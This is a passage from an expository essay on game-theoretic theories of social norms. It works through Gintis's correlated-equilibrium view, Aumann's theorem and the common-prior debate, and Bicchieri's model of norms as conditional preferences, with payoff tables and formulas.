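| | Other always fights | Other always retreats | Other follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| She always fights | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
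| She always retreats | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| She follows the rule | −0.5 | 3 | 2 |

If both follow the rule, each gets 4 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 2. Against a rule-follower, someone who always fights gets 4 when she is first but loses 1 in a fight when she is late, so she averages (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Someone who always retreats gets 2 when she is first and nothing when she is late, an average of 1. Following the rule is therefore strictly best when the other player follows it. It also gives the two players the highest possible total, since they never injure each other. The opposite rule, under which the latecomer fights, is an equilibrium for the same reason.

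Gintis concludes that the norm achieves something no Nash equilibrium of the original game could, but this depends on his assumption that people cannot tell their positions apart. Without that assumption, the game has two asymmetric Nash equilibria, in each of which one person fights and the other retreats. Both people can see who came first, and a public signal can only switch between Nash equilibria, so the order of arrival just picks one of these two at each encounter. The assumption is reasonable for strangers, who have no "row player" and "column player" labels when they meet. A norm about who came first gives them a way to take different roles.

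### A light at which both drivers would rather stop

Gintis says that for a wide range of payoffs, the only Nash equilibrium at a crossing without traffic lights is for both cars to stop. He treats the lights as a norm that gets traffic moving anyway. If a signal alone could do this, norms could produce behaviour that the underlying game does not support.

Consider two drivers who have the same payoffs and can each either stop or go. If mutual stopping is the only Nash equilibrium, it is also the only correlated equilibrium. Stopping must be strictly better against a driver who goes, because otherwise mutual going would be an equilibrium. It must also be strictly better against a driver who stops, because if the two actions were equally good, one driver going while the other stopped would be an equilibrium. Stopping therefore strictly dominates going, and no correlated equilibrium includes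 a strictly dominated action.

Suppose each driver gets 2 if both stop, 1 if only one stops, and 0 if they collide. A driver who sees green knows the other will stop, so she would get 1 by going and 2 by stopping. She therefore stops, and the light fails as a correlating device.

Gintis does require enough surveillance that no driver has an incentive to disobey. Surveillance could only help here by changing these payoffs. No driver in this game wants to run a red light, so drivers who stop at green would have to be the ones fined, and the fine would have to be greater than 1.

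At Lahno's crossing, where each driver wants to go if the other stops, a traffic light works without fines. But Gintis assumes that the two roads never get the same signal, so his light would only switch between the two Nash equilibria in which one driver goes and the other stops. Lahno's all-red phase and Aumann's three-card device support his view better, because they do more than switch between Nash equilibria.

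### Aumann's theorem

Aumann began his 1987 article with a puzzle about Nash equilibrium. A player has reason to do her part only if she expects the other to do his, and he has reason to do his only if he expects her to do hers. The two expectations support each other, but neither player has been given a reason to start. The difficulty disappears if each already knows what the other will do, but Aumann thought this too much to assume. His theorem replaces that knowledge with these assumptions:

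- A state of the world is a complete description of the situation, including what every player does.
- Each player can rule out some states and not others. She knows her own action, so it is the same in all the states that she can't tell apart.
- All players start from the same probabilities for the states. This is the common prior. They may come to disagree later, but only because they have learned different things.
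- In every state, each player is rational: given what she knows, no other action would give her a higher average payoff.

The theorem is that the players' actions then form a correlated equilibrium. To see why, take the Chicken game from earlier. If one player is aggressive and the other yields, the aggressive player gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both yield, each gets 6, and if both are aggressive, each gets 0. Suppose there are four equally likely states.

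| State | Row player | Column player | What the row player knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yields | is aggressive | it is state 1 |
| 2 | yields | yields | it is state 2 or 3 |
| 3 | yields | is aggressive | it is state 2 or 3 |
| 4 | is aggressive | yields | it is state 4 |

The column player knows only his own action. Both players are rational in every state. In state 1 the row player gets 2 by yielding and would get 0 by being aggressive. The other comparisons are the same as with the three-card device. A player who yields averages 4 and would average 3.5 by being aggressive, while a player who is aggressive gets 7 and would get 6 by yielding.

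We can now weight the row player's comparisons by their probabilities. She yields in state 1, which has probability 1/4, and in states 2 and 3, which together have probability 1/2. Yielding contributes (1/4)(2) + (1/2)(4) = 2.5 to her average payoff, while aggression in the same states would contribute (1/4)(0) + (1/2)(3.5) = 1.75. These totals are the two sides of the inequality that a correlated equilibrium must satisfy for a player whose signal is "yield".

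The general proof takes the same steps. Let $P$ be any set of states that player $i$ can't tell apart and in which she chooses $a_i$. Since she is rational, for every alternative $b_i$,

$$E[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \mid P] \;\ge\; E[u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) \mid P].$$

Multiplying both sides by the probability of $P$ and summing over all the sets in which she chooses $a_i$ gives the inequality in the definition of correlated equilibrium. Because all players have the same prior, a single set of probabilities satisfies everyone's inequality.

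In Aumann's proof, the state of the world is the correlating device, and nobody sends a signal. Each player's "instruction" is the action she was going to take anyway. Aumann also proves the converse, that any correlated equilibrium can arise among rational players with a common prior.

If the state already includes people's choices, they may seem to have no freedom. Aumann answers that the model describes the situation as an outside observer sees it, without knowing what the players will choose. Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, objects that uncertainty about another person's choice differs from missing information about the world, and that players can no longer choose independently once a model treats that uncertainty as missing information.

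Even if one accepts the theorem, it doesn't imply that people have a norm. Two strangers who each fight with probability 2/3 over land worth 4 also satisfy its conclusion, because every mixed Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium.

### Without a common prior

Aumann uses a zero-sum game to show how much depends on the common prior. The table gives the row player's winnings.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
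|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can guarantee winning at least 1 by choosing the top row, and the column player can limit his loss to 1 by choosing the left column. With a common prior, rational players will do exactly this. But suppose they have different priors and avoid those two actions. Each believes they have a 2/3 chance of winning 9 and a 1/3 chance of losing 9, for an average gain of 3. Each would expect only 2 from switching to the safe action. Both are therefore rational to avoid it, although only one of them can profit from the game.

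Aumann found that equilibria with different priors generally rule out very little. For example, two people in a contest over land might each believe that custom favors them. Both would fight, each expecting to get 4, but they would get −1 on average.

Gintis argues that people have the same prior because they have the same culture. According to *Bayesian Rationality and Social Epistemology*, a chapter of his 2009 book, norms coordinate what people do and provide the shared beliefs that make coordination possible. Gintis and Helbing (2015), in *Homo Socialis*, give the example of two friends who agree to have lunch in the city but forget to say when or where. Meeting at any given time and place is a Nash equilibrium. If both know a custom of meeting at noon in the city's most popular spot, and agree on which spot that is, they will find each other.

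Gintis allows for some differences between people. If following the norm is strictly best, small differences in preferences won't change anyone's behaviour. People may even have different priors, as optimists and pessimists do, provided everyone knows the types and how common each is, because that knowledge can sometimes be built into a larger model with a common prior. But people who disagree fundamentally about how their society works "do not dance to a choreographer's instructions".

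### Do rational people have to share a prior?

Aumann defended the common prior by appealing to rationality rather than culture. He argued that tastes are personal, but that people ask experts how likely something is and criticise one another for wishful thinking. In his view, two people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. He counted upbringing and even genes as information.

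Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks, as Aumann had, why economists let people differ in their tastes but not in their probabilities. According to Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, Morris found that most of the usual answers are pragmatic. Economists worry, for instance, that they could explain anything if they were free to choose a different prior for each person. Hédoin replies that choosing different tastes for each person is no less arbitrary.

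There is also evidence against the assumption of a common prior. If traders shared a prior, one trader's willingness to sell a share would make the other reconsider buying it, and in theory they would never trade merely because they disagreed about its value. Real traders constantly trade for this reason, and people with much the same information bet against each other on sport.

The economist Faruk Gul raised a deeper objection in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, written in the 1990s and reprinted in 2023. He asked what the prior represents. It might be what people believed at some earlier time, before they had learned anything. But then they once had beliefs about their own future actions, which is odd, and there is no evident reason why everyone's beliefs were the same. Or there might have been no earlier time, and the model describes what people believe now about each other's actions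 and beliefs. The prior is then only notation, and it is hard to say what it means for people to have the same one.

In his 1998 reply, Aumann said that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, as idealised situations often are in theoretical arguments. He assumed that people with the same information assign the same probabilities, and that they revise these by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. From this he proved that they have a common prior. Hédoin calls the proof tautological because its first assumption is more or less a restatement of the common prior. Aumann had tried another argument in a 1985 working paper. The economist Gilboa reports that Aumann left it out of the published article because he had found a flaw in it.

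Bonanno and Nehring (1996) give a better answer to Gul's question about meaning. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information* restates the assumption in terms of the beliefs that people actually have, with no earlier stage. This gives the assumption a meaning but doesn't show that it is true. Even a sound argument for it might establish less than it seems to. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* distinguishes between starting from a common prior and knowing what that prior is. Aumann's proof needs only that players start from a common prior, because each player's calculation uses only her own probabilities.

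It may be impossible to find out whether a society has a common prior by asking people what they expect others to do, what they think others expect, and so on. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proves that if people agree on which states are possible, a model with a common prior can reproduce all their answers up to any finite level. This holds even for Aumann's two players who both expect to win 3. So if Gintis is right that culture gives people a common prior, the evidence will have to come mainly from how people behave.

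Hédoin supports Gintis's general approach but argues that rationality could not produce a common prior about social life. In a lottery, two people can work out the same odds from the number of tickets. But the chance that Bob will stop at a crossing depends on what Bob expects, including what he expects of Ann. Even if there were one reasonable way to form such expectations, Ann should use it only if she thinks Bob uses it too.

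Hédoin considers two other sources of agreement. People may all know that they belong to the same community, although he admits it is unclear how this would make them agree in such detail. Or they may reason alike, an idea he takes from Lewis. A driver who sees a red light infers that the cross traffic will keep moving. This does not follow logically from the light, and the inference is safe only if other drivers draw it too. Hédoin proves that people who draw the same conclusions from the same facts, and expect each other to do so, can be modelled as if they had a common prior, even if they never had beliefs about their own future actions.

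These objections weaken Aumann's argument more than Gintis's. Aumann wanted to show that rationality makes equilibrium unavoidable, but he hasn't shown this unless he has a good argument for the common prior. Gintis relies on culture for the prior, so his claim may be true of some societies and false of others.

### Expectations that the theory takes for granted

But if culture supplies the prior, the theory assumes much of what a theory of norms should explain. A state of the world includes everybody's actions, so people with a common prior already agree on how likely others are to keep to the right, respect a first arrival's claim or meet for lunch at noon. Given that agreement, Aumann's theorem explains why nobody wants to deviate, but not how people came to agree.

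Gintis partly accepts this. As Lahno points out, Gintis wrote in 2009 that the theory gives no reason why players would have common priors, or why they would choose one equilibrium over another. In the 2010 article he leaves it to social theory to explain how norms form and change. He adds that the conditions for a norm hold fully only in an idealised society, and that moving from one norm to another takes collective action and "individual heroism", which game theory cannot yet explain. Gintis and Helbing likewise deny that the choreographer is a dictator, since people generally don't follow norms they consider illegitimate, and they create and change norms by acting together. The movements for gender and racial equality succeeded in many countries even though they began by opposing the schools, churches, media and legal systems that pass norms on.

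In *Decision and Game Theory as the Analytical Core of All the Behavioural Sciences*, a review of a later Gintis book, Tutić (2019) sees the dependence on shared beliefs as a discovery. He considers the idea that norms are correlated equilibria one of the most profound for social theory. The idea gives mathematical form to the American sociologist Talcott Parsons's thesis that people who only pursue their own interests, with no shared rules, cannot form a stable society. Many sociologists who use game theory had hoped to derive social order from individual rationality alone, but Gintis's work suggests that this can't be done.

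Gintis went on to question whether one can explain society in terms of individuals at all, since a common prior seems to be a fact about the group. Tutić thinks this goes too far. Most social scientists who start from individuals already accept causes above the individual level, such as a shared culture.

### When people know more than the norm allows for

Aumann's theorem has another condition, which Gintis calls the omniscience of the choreographer. In the proof, the correlating device is the state of the world itself, so each person's instruction takes account of everything she knows. Real norms are much cruder, and a person may know something that makes following her instruction bad for her.

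In Gintis's example, a police officer gets a reward for each accurate crime report, but reporting has a private cost that varies from case to case. The cost may be high if the offender belongs to the officer's own ethnic group or offers a bribe, which she would forgo by reporting him. A self-interested officer reports a crime only if the cost is no greater than the reward. Suppose the reward is 10, and reporting costs her 4 if the offender is a stranger, 12 if he belongs to her group and 15 if he offers a bribe. She will report only the stranger, so self-interested officers won't follow a norm of reporting every offender.

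Gintis therefore supposes that the officers have absorbed a police culture of honesty. A person has a normative predisposition of strength $\alpha$ if she prefers to follow the norm unless another action would give her more than $\alpha$ extra. An officer now reports a crime if the private cost of reporting it is below the reward plus $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 3, she reports the member of her own group, at a net loss of 2, but she still takes the bribe. If $\alpha$ is 6, she reports everyone. The norm is secure only if $\alpha$ is at least as large as the most that any officer could gain by breaking it.

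A town could also raise the reward above 15, but Gintis and Helbing argue that it may be cheaper to employ people who care about doing the job properly. They add that money is a poor substitute for commitment in jobs where employers can't measure performance reliably, such as teaching and medicine. A physician ought to ignore her own profit when she recommends a treatment, but she faces serious sanctions only for the most flagrant violations.

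### Helping people in good standing

In Gintis's other model, people may need a normative predisposition even when they have nothing to gain by breaking the norm. In each period, one person can help another in need. Helping lowers the giver's payoff by $c$ and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, $b$. In the next period, the person who was in need becomes the giver and meets someone new.

If everyone knows what everyone has done, people can follow the norm "help those in good standing". A giver who breaks it loses her own good standing for ever, and with it any prospect of help. Let $p$ be the chance, in each period, that someone who is waiting becomes the next person in need. Gintis shows that helping is worthwhile if people value a payoff in the next period at more than

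$$\frac{c}{c + p(b-c)}$$

of the same payoff now. If help costs 1 and is worth 3, and $p$ is one in ten, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Reasonably patient people will help one another out of self-interest.

Now suppose that a giver knows only whether the recipient helped the last time he was the giver. Alice meets Bob, who refused to help Carole. He may have been selfish, or he may have been right to refuse because Carole had refused somebody else. Alice can't tell, so her treatment of Bob can depend only on what he did, not on whether Carole deserved help. Bob therefore gains nothing by considering Carole's record. But if he will ignore her record, Carole has no reason to help anyone when it is her turn. By this reasoning, no equilibrium in which people choose without randomising can sustain help. Gintis argues that the same is true if givers know any fixed number of past actions.

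Help can survive if givers always help people who helped last time and help the others with probability $1 - c/b$, which is 2/3 with these numbers. Ignoring the delay, a giver who helps loses 1 and later receives help worth 3, for a net gain of 2. One who refuses loses nothing and later receives help worth 3 with probability 2/3, which also gives an average gain of 2. This is an equilibrium, but because givers do equally well either way, they have no reason to follow the norm. Even the slightest normative predisposition would give them one. If they also favour their friends or people of their own religion, the predisposition has to be stronger than the favouritism.

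A reliable community list of who was in good standing would also solve this problem, because Alice could consult it before she met Bob, and self-interest would again be enough. The police example is harder, because an officer who knows exactly what the norm requires still has a reason to take the bribe.

### Whether this is still rational choice

Lahno objects that a normative predisposition is inconsistent with the standard assumption that people choose whatever best serves their aims, since an officer who reports a crime at a net loss of 2 does not choose what best serves hers. Gintis and Helbing answer that people can value honesty for its own sake. They weigh it against money and other goods, and sometimes give it up if keeping it would mean losing too much of these, as a rational person would with anything she values. On this view, the officer's payoff from reporting is the reward plus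 $\alpha$, and she does what she most wants.

This makes the officer rational by changing her payoffs, so the signal no longer explains what she does. In Gintis's example, her payoff doesn't depend on what other officers do, so the officers have nothing to coordinate. The change is also unusual, since game theory normally attaches payoffs to outcomes, whereas here she values the same report more because a norm calls for it.

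If the predisposition $\alpha$ is strong enough, signals can also make any pattern of behaviour stable. In Lahno's prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 if both cooperate and 5 if she alone defects. If both players have an $\alpha$ above 2, they will follow a norm of cooperation even if they meet only once. The drivers who would rather stop at a green light will go if their $\alpha$ is above 1. The explanation is therefore informative only if $\alpha$ can be measured independently. Gintis believes that genes and culture have evolved together to give many people a fairly high $\alpha$.

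Lahno also points out that a predisposition to follow norms could help to explain the shared expectations that Gintis's theory assumes. If everyone knew that enough people would follow a norm whatever others did, the rest would have a reason to expect compliance, and so a reason to comply themselves. Gintis overlooks this and uses the predisposition only to explain why people comply when self-interest gives them no reason to, as in the helping model, or a reason not to, as in the police example.

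Gintis largely agrees with the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri that norms turn games of partly conflicting interests into games of coordination. But his police model treats $\alpha$, the strength of the police culture, as a fixed number, and it does not explain what happens to an officer's honesty when she finds out that her colleagues take bribes.

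## Bicchieri: norms as conditional preferences and expectations

If Gintis's police officer finds out that her colleagues take bribes, she may start taking them too. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri builds this possibility into her definition of a social norm, in which people are willing to follow a norm only while they expect enough others to comply and believe that enough others expect them to comply. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri (2006) calls the definition a "rational reconstruction". She claims that it predicts how people's behaviour will change if their expectations do, not that people reason this way before they act.

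### The conditions one by one

The definition concerns a rule for a certain type of situation, which must be a mixed-motive game, meaning that people's interests partly conflict but all can gain by acting together. The rule is a social norm in a population if enough people meet two conditions:

1. Contingency: the person knows that the rule exists and applies to situations of this type.
2. Conditional preference: she prefers to follow the rule in these situations if she has two expectations.
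   - Empirical expectation: she believes that enough people follow the rule.
   - Normative expectation: she believes that enough people expect her to follow it. Some people comply only if they also believe that these others want them to comply and may reward or punish them.

The first condition limits a norm to certain kinds of situation. A norm of revenge may not apply if the death was an accident, and a norm of returning favours may not apply if the favour was a bribe. People can therefore escape a norm by avoiding the situations it covers, or by disputing what kind of situation they are in.

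People usually form empirical expectations by watching what others do. When a norm governs private behaviour, they have to judge compliance by the visible effects of that behaviour. A community that disapproves of premarital sex may go by the number of teenage pregnancies, and will overestimate compliance if couples take precautions. Bicchieri suspects that such norms last longer than others because few people see the violations, but that they may collapse quickly once the violations become public knowledge. People differ in how many followers they consider "enough", and each person acts on her own estimate of how many others comply. Bicchieri therefore doesn't require common knowledge of how many people comply, whereas Lewis and Vanderschraaf made common knowledge part of their definitions of convention.

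Bicchieri mostly uses "expect her to follow it" to mean that others think the person has an obligation to follow the norm, not just that they predict she will. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020) state explicitly in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* that the person believes enough others think she ought to conform. This "ought" differs from the one in "you ought to drive on the right", which is only advice to anyone who wants to avoid a crash.

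Some people meet these expectations because they fear punishment, some because they want to please others, and some because they accept the expectations as reasonable. The first two motives work only if others can find out what a person did, so a norm can survive where people act anonymously only if enough of them accept it as reasonable.

Expectations alone don't produce compliance. Someone cutting a cake may know that everyone cuts equal slices and expects her to do the same, and still take a bigger one when nobody is looking. She must also prefer to follow the rule, and this preference must depend on her expectations, so that it could change if they did. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect one another to, but they would wear them anyway, so this is a shared habit rather than a social norm. Someone who refuses to kill even where killing has become common is following a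 moral rule. People can also follow the same practice for different reasons. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Bicchieri's later work gives the example of handwashing. Some people wash their hands for their own health, while others do it as their share of a common effort and would stop if nobody else joined in.

### Norms that nobody follows and norms that nobody likes

The definition refers to what people would prefer if they had certain expectations, so a norm can exist without being followed. Bicchieri calls people who meet the two conditions "conditional followers". A norm exists if there are enough of them, but a population follows it only if enough of them also have those expectations.

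Her main example of a hidden norm comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who studied the Ik, a hunter-gatherer people, during a famine. He reported in 1972 that they mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help that they would have to repay. They hunted alone and in secret because they would have had to share their catch with anyone they met. They would have had no reason for this secrecy without a norm of sharing or returning favours, though an observer who only counted gifts would conclude that they had no such norm.

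People may also stop following a norm because they have lost confidence in one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a large group of thieves moving into an honest community. People stop expecting honesty and see no reason to be honest themselves. According to the entry, the norm would then probably cease to exist. By the 2006 definition, however, it would still exist, though unfollowed, as long as enough people would be honest again if they expected honesty from others. If these conditional preferences survive, changing people's expectations may be enough to revive the norm.

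The opposite can happen too, when everyone follows a norm that hardly anyone likes. Psychologists call the cause pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide an opinion they share and each takes the others' public behaviour as a sign that they disagree. Bicchieri's example is a community in which many women dislike wearing a veil. Each sees the others wearing one and infers that they do so from religious conviction and expect her to do the same. She therefore wears one too, which gives the others more reason to make the same mistake.

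Bicchieri also cites a survey from the early 1970s in which every landlord interviewed in Oregon was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would be. The veil is the more stable case, because it is visible and the first woman to go without it risks punishment. In both cases people are wrong about what others think, but an equilibrium requires only that they correctly predict what others will do, and the women do. Lewis would not call the practice a convention, since he required common knowledge of people's preferences. Bicchieri's definition covers it because it depends only on what each woman believes about the others. Persuading people that such a norm is bad may not help to end it, since most of them already think so and need to find out that the others agree.

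### Conventions and social norms

Bicchieri separates social norms from descriptive norms, such as fashions, which people follow because they expect others to. A fashion doesn't require anyone to believe that they ought to follow it. The wish to match others may also be one-sided, as when someone copies a trendsetter who doesn't care whether anyone does.

Bicchieri defines a convention as a descriptive norm that people follow in a coordination game where anyone who deviates alone does strictly worse. Traders on a stock exchange floor, for instance, signal their orders with their fingers. A trader who invents her own signals loses the chance to trade, but nobody blames her. Conventions serve the interests of those who follow them, so an empirical expectation is enough to make people comply.

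Social norms require people to do things that are not in their narrow self-interest, such as cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Bicchieri argues that a norm turns such a game into a coordination game by changing what people prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms even states that a social norm can never be an equilibrium of a mixed-motive game.

That is true of the prisoner's dilemma but not of every game that mixes conflict with a chance of joint gain. In Gintis's contest over land, the rule that the first to arrive keeps the land is already an equilibrium with the original payoffs. Grose and Paternotte (2013), in *Social Norms*, point out that Bicchieri describes mixed-motive games so loosely that most games qualify. Her claim about transformation should therefore be limited to games in which following the norm isn't already an equilibrium.

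Some of Bicchieri's own examples also cross the boundary. She says conventions can become social norms when breaking them harms other people. A trader who makes the wrong signal hurts only herself, but a reckless driver endangers others, who will blame her. A stag hunter who goes off after a hare may leave the rest with nothing, so they may start to punish desertion. But hunting stag together was already an equilibrium, so here the norm adds blame and punishment to a solution people had reason to follow anyway. Bicchieri accepts that the boundaries are blurred in real life.

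### The prisoner's dilemma with a norm

In Bicchieri's prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. To show what a norm does to this game, she subtracts from each player's payoff a penalty for violations. Player $i$'s utility, when the players' actions are $s$, is

$$U_i(s) = \pi_i(s) - k_i \max_{s_{-j}\in L_{-j}}\;\max_{m\neq j}\bigl\{\pi_m(N_j(s_{-j}),\,s_{-j}) - \pi_m(s),\;0\bigr\}.$$

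Here $\pi_i(s)$ is the original payoff, and $j$ is the player who breaks the norm, who may be $i$. $N_j(s_{-j})$ is the action that the norm prescribes for $j$ when the others play $s_{-j}$, and $L_{-j}$ is the set of $s_{-j}$ for which it prescribes an action. The expression in braces is what another player, $m$, loses because $j$ broke the norm. The inner maximum picks the player who loses most. The outer maximum deals with norms that apply to several players at once, and makes no difference in this example. The nonnegative number $k_i$ measures how sensitive player $i$ is to the norm.

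A player's utility is her original payoff minus $k$ times the largest loss that a violation causes to anyone but the violator. With more than two players, only the loss to the worst-affected victim counts, so a player who lowers the payoffs of a thousand others by 1 each incurs the same penalty as one who lowers a single other player's payoff by 1.

Suppose the norm requires each player to cooperate with someone who cooperates, but doesn't specify how to treat a defector. A cooperator whose partner defects gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. Each player's utilities, with his own $k$, are then as follows.

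| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | −3k |
| She defects | 4 − 3k | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, she gets 3 by cooperating and 4 − 3k by defecting. She prefers to cooperate if

$$4 - 3k < 3, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad k > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

If she defected, she would gain 1 and he would lose 3, so she cooperates if she gives his loss more than a third of the weight she gives her own gain. If $k$ exceeds 1/3 for both players, mutual cooperation is a strict equilibrium. If either has a lower $k$, that player will defect, and the other then does best to defect too.

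Mutual defection is also a strict equilibrium, however sensitive the players are. Against a defector, a player gets 1 by defecting and −3k by cooperating, and −3k is never more than 0. So in Bicchieri's model, nobody cooperates with a person she expects to defect. This is the biggest difference from Gintis's account, in which a strong enough normative predisposition makes a person cooperate even with someone who defects.

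The formula also distinguishes following a norm from benevolence, which can look the same from outside. In an experiment Bicchieri proposes, the experimenter first finds people who cooperate whenever they expect the other player to. The experimenter then tells them that the other player will have to do the opposite of whatever they choose, so one of the two must exploit the other. A benevolent person would rather be exploited, if she doesn't lose too much by it. A norm follower who is not also benevolent has no reason to prefer that. In the table, she gets $4 - 3k$ by exploiting the other player and $-3k$ by being exploited, so she is 4 better off as the exploiter whatever her $k$.

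A norm is harder to distinguish from a dislike of inequality. Suppose a player subtracts from her payoff a fraction $\beta$ of the amount by which she is ahead. Exploiting a cooperator then gives her $4 - 4\beta$, so she prefers mutual cooperation if $\beta$ exceeds 1/4, while mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Bicchieri and Sontuoso object that theories of this kind assume a fixed idea of fairness, whereas what people consider fair varies with the group and the situation. Choices in a single prisoner's dilemma can't distinguish the two explanations. They predict different behavior when people face the same payoffs but have different beliefs about what others think is right, so Bicchieri's experiments with dictator games vary those beliefs.

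### How sure a follower has to be

A norm follower seldom knows whether a stranger also follows the norm. Bicchieri represents this as a Bayesian game, in which chance decides the type of each player and people assign probabilities to the types they may meet. Let $p$ be the probability that the other player will cooperate. By cooperating, a player with sensitivity $k$ expects $3p - 3k(1-p)$, and by defecting she expects $(4-3k)p + (1-p)$. Cooperating is better if

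$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{6k}.$$

If $k$ is 1, she has to think it more than two thirds likely that the other will cooperate. If $k$ is 2, the threshold falls to about 58%. It stays above one half however sensitive she is, because sensitivity also makes being the victim of a violation worse. Without that extra loss to victims, the threshold would be $1/(3k)$, and very sensitive people would cooperate with almost anyone.

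Bicchieri's appendix gives a simpler rule for a similar game in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each. It says that a sensitive player cooperates if she thinks it more than 50% likely that the other is sensitive too. This rule doesn't follow from the appendix's payoffs. When both players have a $k$ of 2, cooperating yields 2 or −4 and defecting yields 0 or 1, so the probability that the other player is sensitive must be above 5/7, or about 71%, for her to cooperate.

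In experiments where groups repeatedly play a game like the prisoner's dilemma, many people often cooperate at first, but cooperation declines steeply once some players defect. On Bicchieri's account, those who then stop cooperating may care about the norm as much as before, but they no longer expect enough people to follow it.

### Cues as correlating devices

Aumann's correlated equilibrium adds signals to a game without changing its payoffs, and in the original prisoner's dilemma no signal can make anyone cooperate. Bicchieri's definition doesn't use this concept. She first changes the payoffs, which creates a new game with two strict equilibria. Shared expectations then settle people on one of them, and whatever produces those expectations acts as a correlating device.

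Bicchieri argues that situational cues do much to determine which norm people follow. People sometimes weigh the consequences of their actions, but more often they take what she calls the heuristic route, comparing a new situation with familiar ones and doing what is normal there. They draw on scripts, stored knowledge of how events such as a lecture or a restaurant meal usually go. A traveller tips the waiter at a roadside diner she will never visit again because the setting calls up the usual script. She may leave no tip abroad, where the cues are less familiar.

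A cue can coordinate people even if it isn't perfectly reliable. Suppose two players both have a $k$ of 1, and a cue in the setting suggests cooperation. Both notice it 40% of the time, neither does 40% of the time, and only one does the remaining 20% of the time, with each player equally likely to be the one. A player who notices the cue knows there is an 80% chance that the other has too. This is above her threshold of two thirds, so she cooperates if she expects people who notice the cue to cooperate. A player who doesn't notice it defects, because the chance that the other has noticed it is only 20%. Each player does strictly best by following this pattern if the other does, so it is a strict correlated equilibrium of the new game.

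This example assumes that the players already care about the norm and that the cue changes only what they expect of each other. On Bicchieri's account, a cue can also bring a norm to mind and so change what people prefer. Aumann's theory has no counterpart to this effect, because signals in it change only beliefs.

People often follow scripts without thinking, but Bicchieri argues that their beliefs and preferences still matter, because these can be dispositions that become apparent only when something goes wrong. A man who tells the truth without thinking may not realise that he was counting on others' honesty until he learns that they lie to him. If he then starts to lie, his honesty was already conditional on expecting others to be honest.

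### Not knowing which norm applies

The 2006 formula assumes that everyone knows what the norm prescribes. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2015), in *I cannot cheat on you after we talk*, drop this assumption. They let people consider several rules and assign probabilities to the actions that might be appropriate. They call these probabilities a norm-conjecture.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a rule of efficiency recommends mutual cooperation, which has the highest total payoff. A rule of equality allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, since each gives the players equal payoffs. Someone who has both rules in mind may not be sure that defecting is wrong. Suppose she gives cooperation a probability $q$ of being the appropriate action, and believes that the other player will cooperate and sees things the same way. She then thinks he expects an average of $3q$. If she defects he gets 0, so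 the penalty is $k$ times $3q$, and she cooperates if

$$k > \frac{1}{3q}.$$

Her $k$ must exceed 2/3 if she considers the two actions equally likely to be appropriate, but only 1/3, as before, if she is certain that cooperation is the norm. This helps to explain why people cooperate more after talking to one another. According to Bicchieri and Sontuoso, relevant conversation focuses people on the actions that a salient norm prescribes. In the example, conversation raises $q$, so some people who were not sensitive enough to cooperate before now do.

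The later model's penalty also adds up the losses of all the other players, whereas the earlier model counted only the loss of the worst-affected one. A player no longer suffers an extra penalty for being a victim, and the penalty disappears unless she believes that every other player will follow some rule. This requirement makes the preference explicitly conditional, but it is strict for large groups, where people generally tolerate some violations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry says that there is still work to do on a general model that combines the two kinds of expectation and applies to any game.

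### One encounter or many

Bicchieri models a single encounter, while Binmore treats social life as an indefinitely repeated game in which a norm only has to select one of the many equilibria. Grose and Paternotte argue that the two approaches are harder to combine than they look, because they treat punishment differently. Binmore treats it as a move in the game, such as refusing to cooperate with someone who defected last time, whereas Bicchieri treats it as one reason people's preferences change and leaves it out of her formula.

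The formula's penalty also cannot represent punishment, as Grose and Paternotte note, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Punishment falls on the person who broke the norm, but in the formula a player also loses utility when somebody else breaks it. The penalty makes more sense as the violator's guilt and the victim's resentment. The formula therefore fits people who accept the norm as legitimate better than it fits those who comply out of fear.

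Adding fines to the model would not be simple either. If every defector pays a fine of more than 1, defecting is worse than cooperating whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, and no player's choice depends on what she expects of the other. To keep both equilibria, the fine must fall only on players who defect against a cooperator, or only when enough people care about the norm to impose it.

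Grose and Paternotte also think that norms need not coordinate anyone in Bicchieri's model, because once preferences have changed, following the norm is the only rational outcome. The table contradicts this, since mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every value of $k$. Bicchieri herself says that a norm both changes the game and helps people select one of the resulting equilibria.

Grose and Paternotte's objection about context is more serious. In Bicchieri's account, expectations trigger a player's preference for following a norm, and the player also uses them to predict what others will do. The usual theory of Bayesian games allows only for the second role, because it fixes the possible types of player at the start. If every change in expectations may also trigger a new norm, Bicchieri's theory can explain any behaviour after the fact. A defender could explain continued cooperation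 by saying that the norm still holds, and a breakdown by saying that expectations must have changed. Grose and Paternotte make a similar complaint about Binmore, who can say that people are still acting out of habit whenever they don't play an equilibrium of the game they are actually in.

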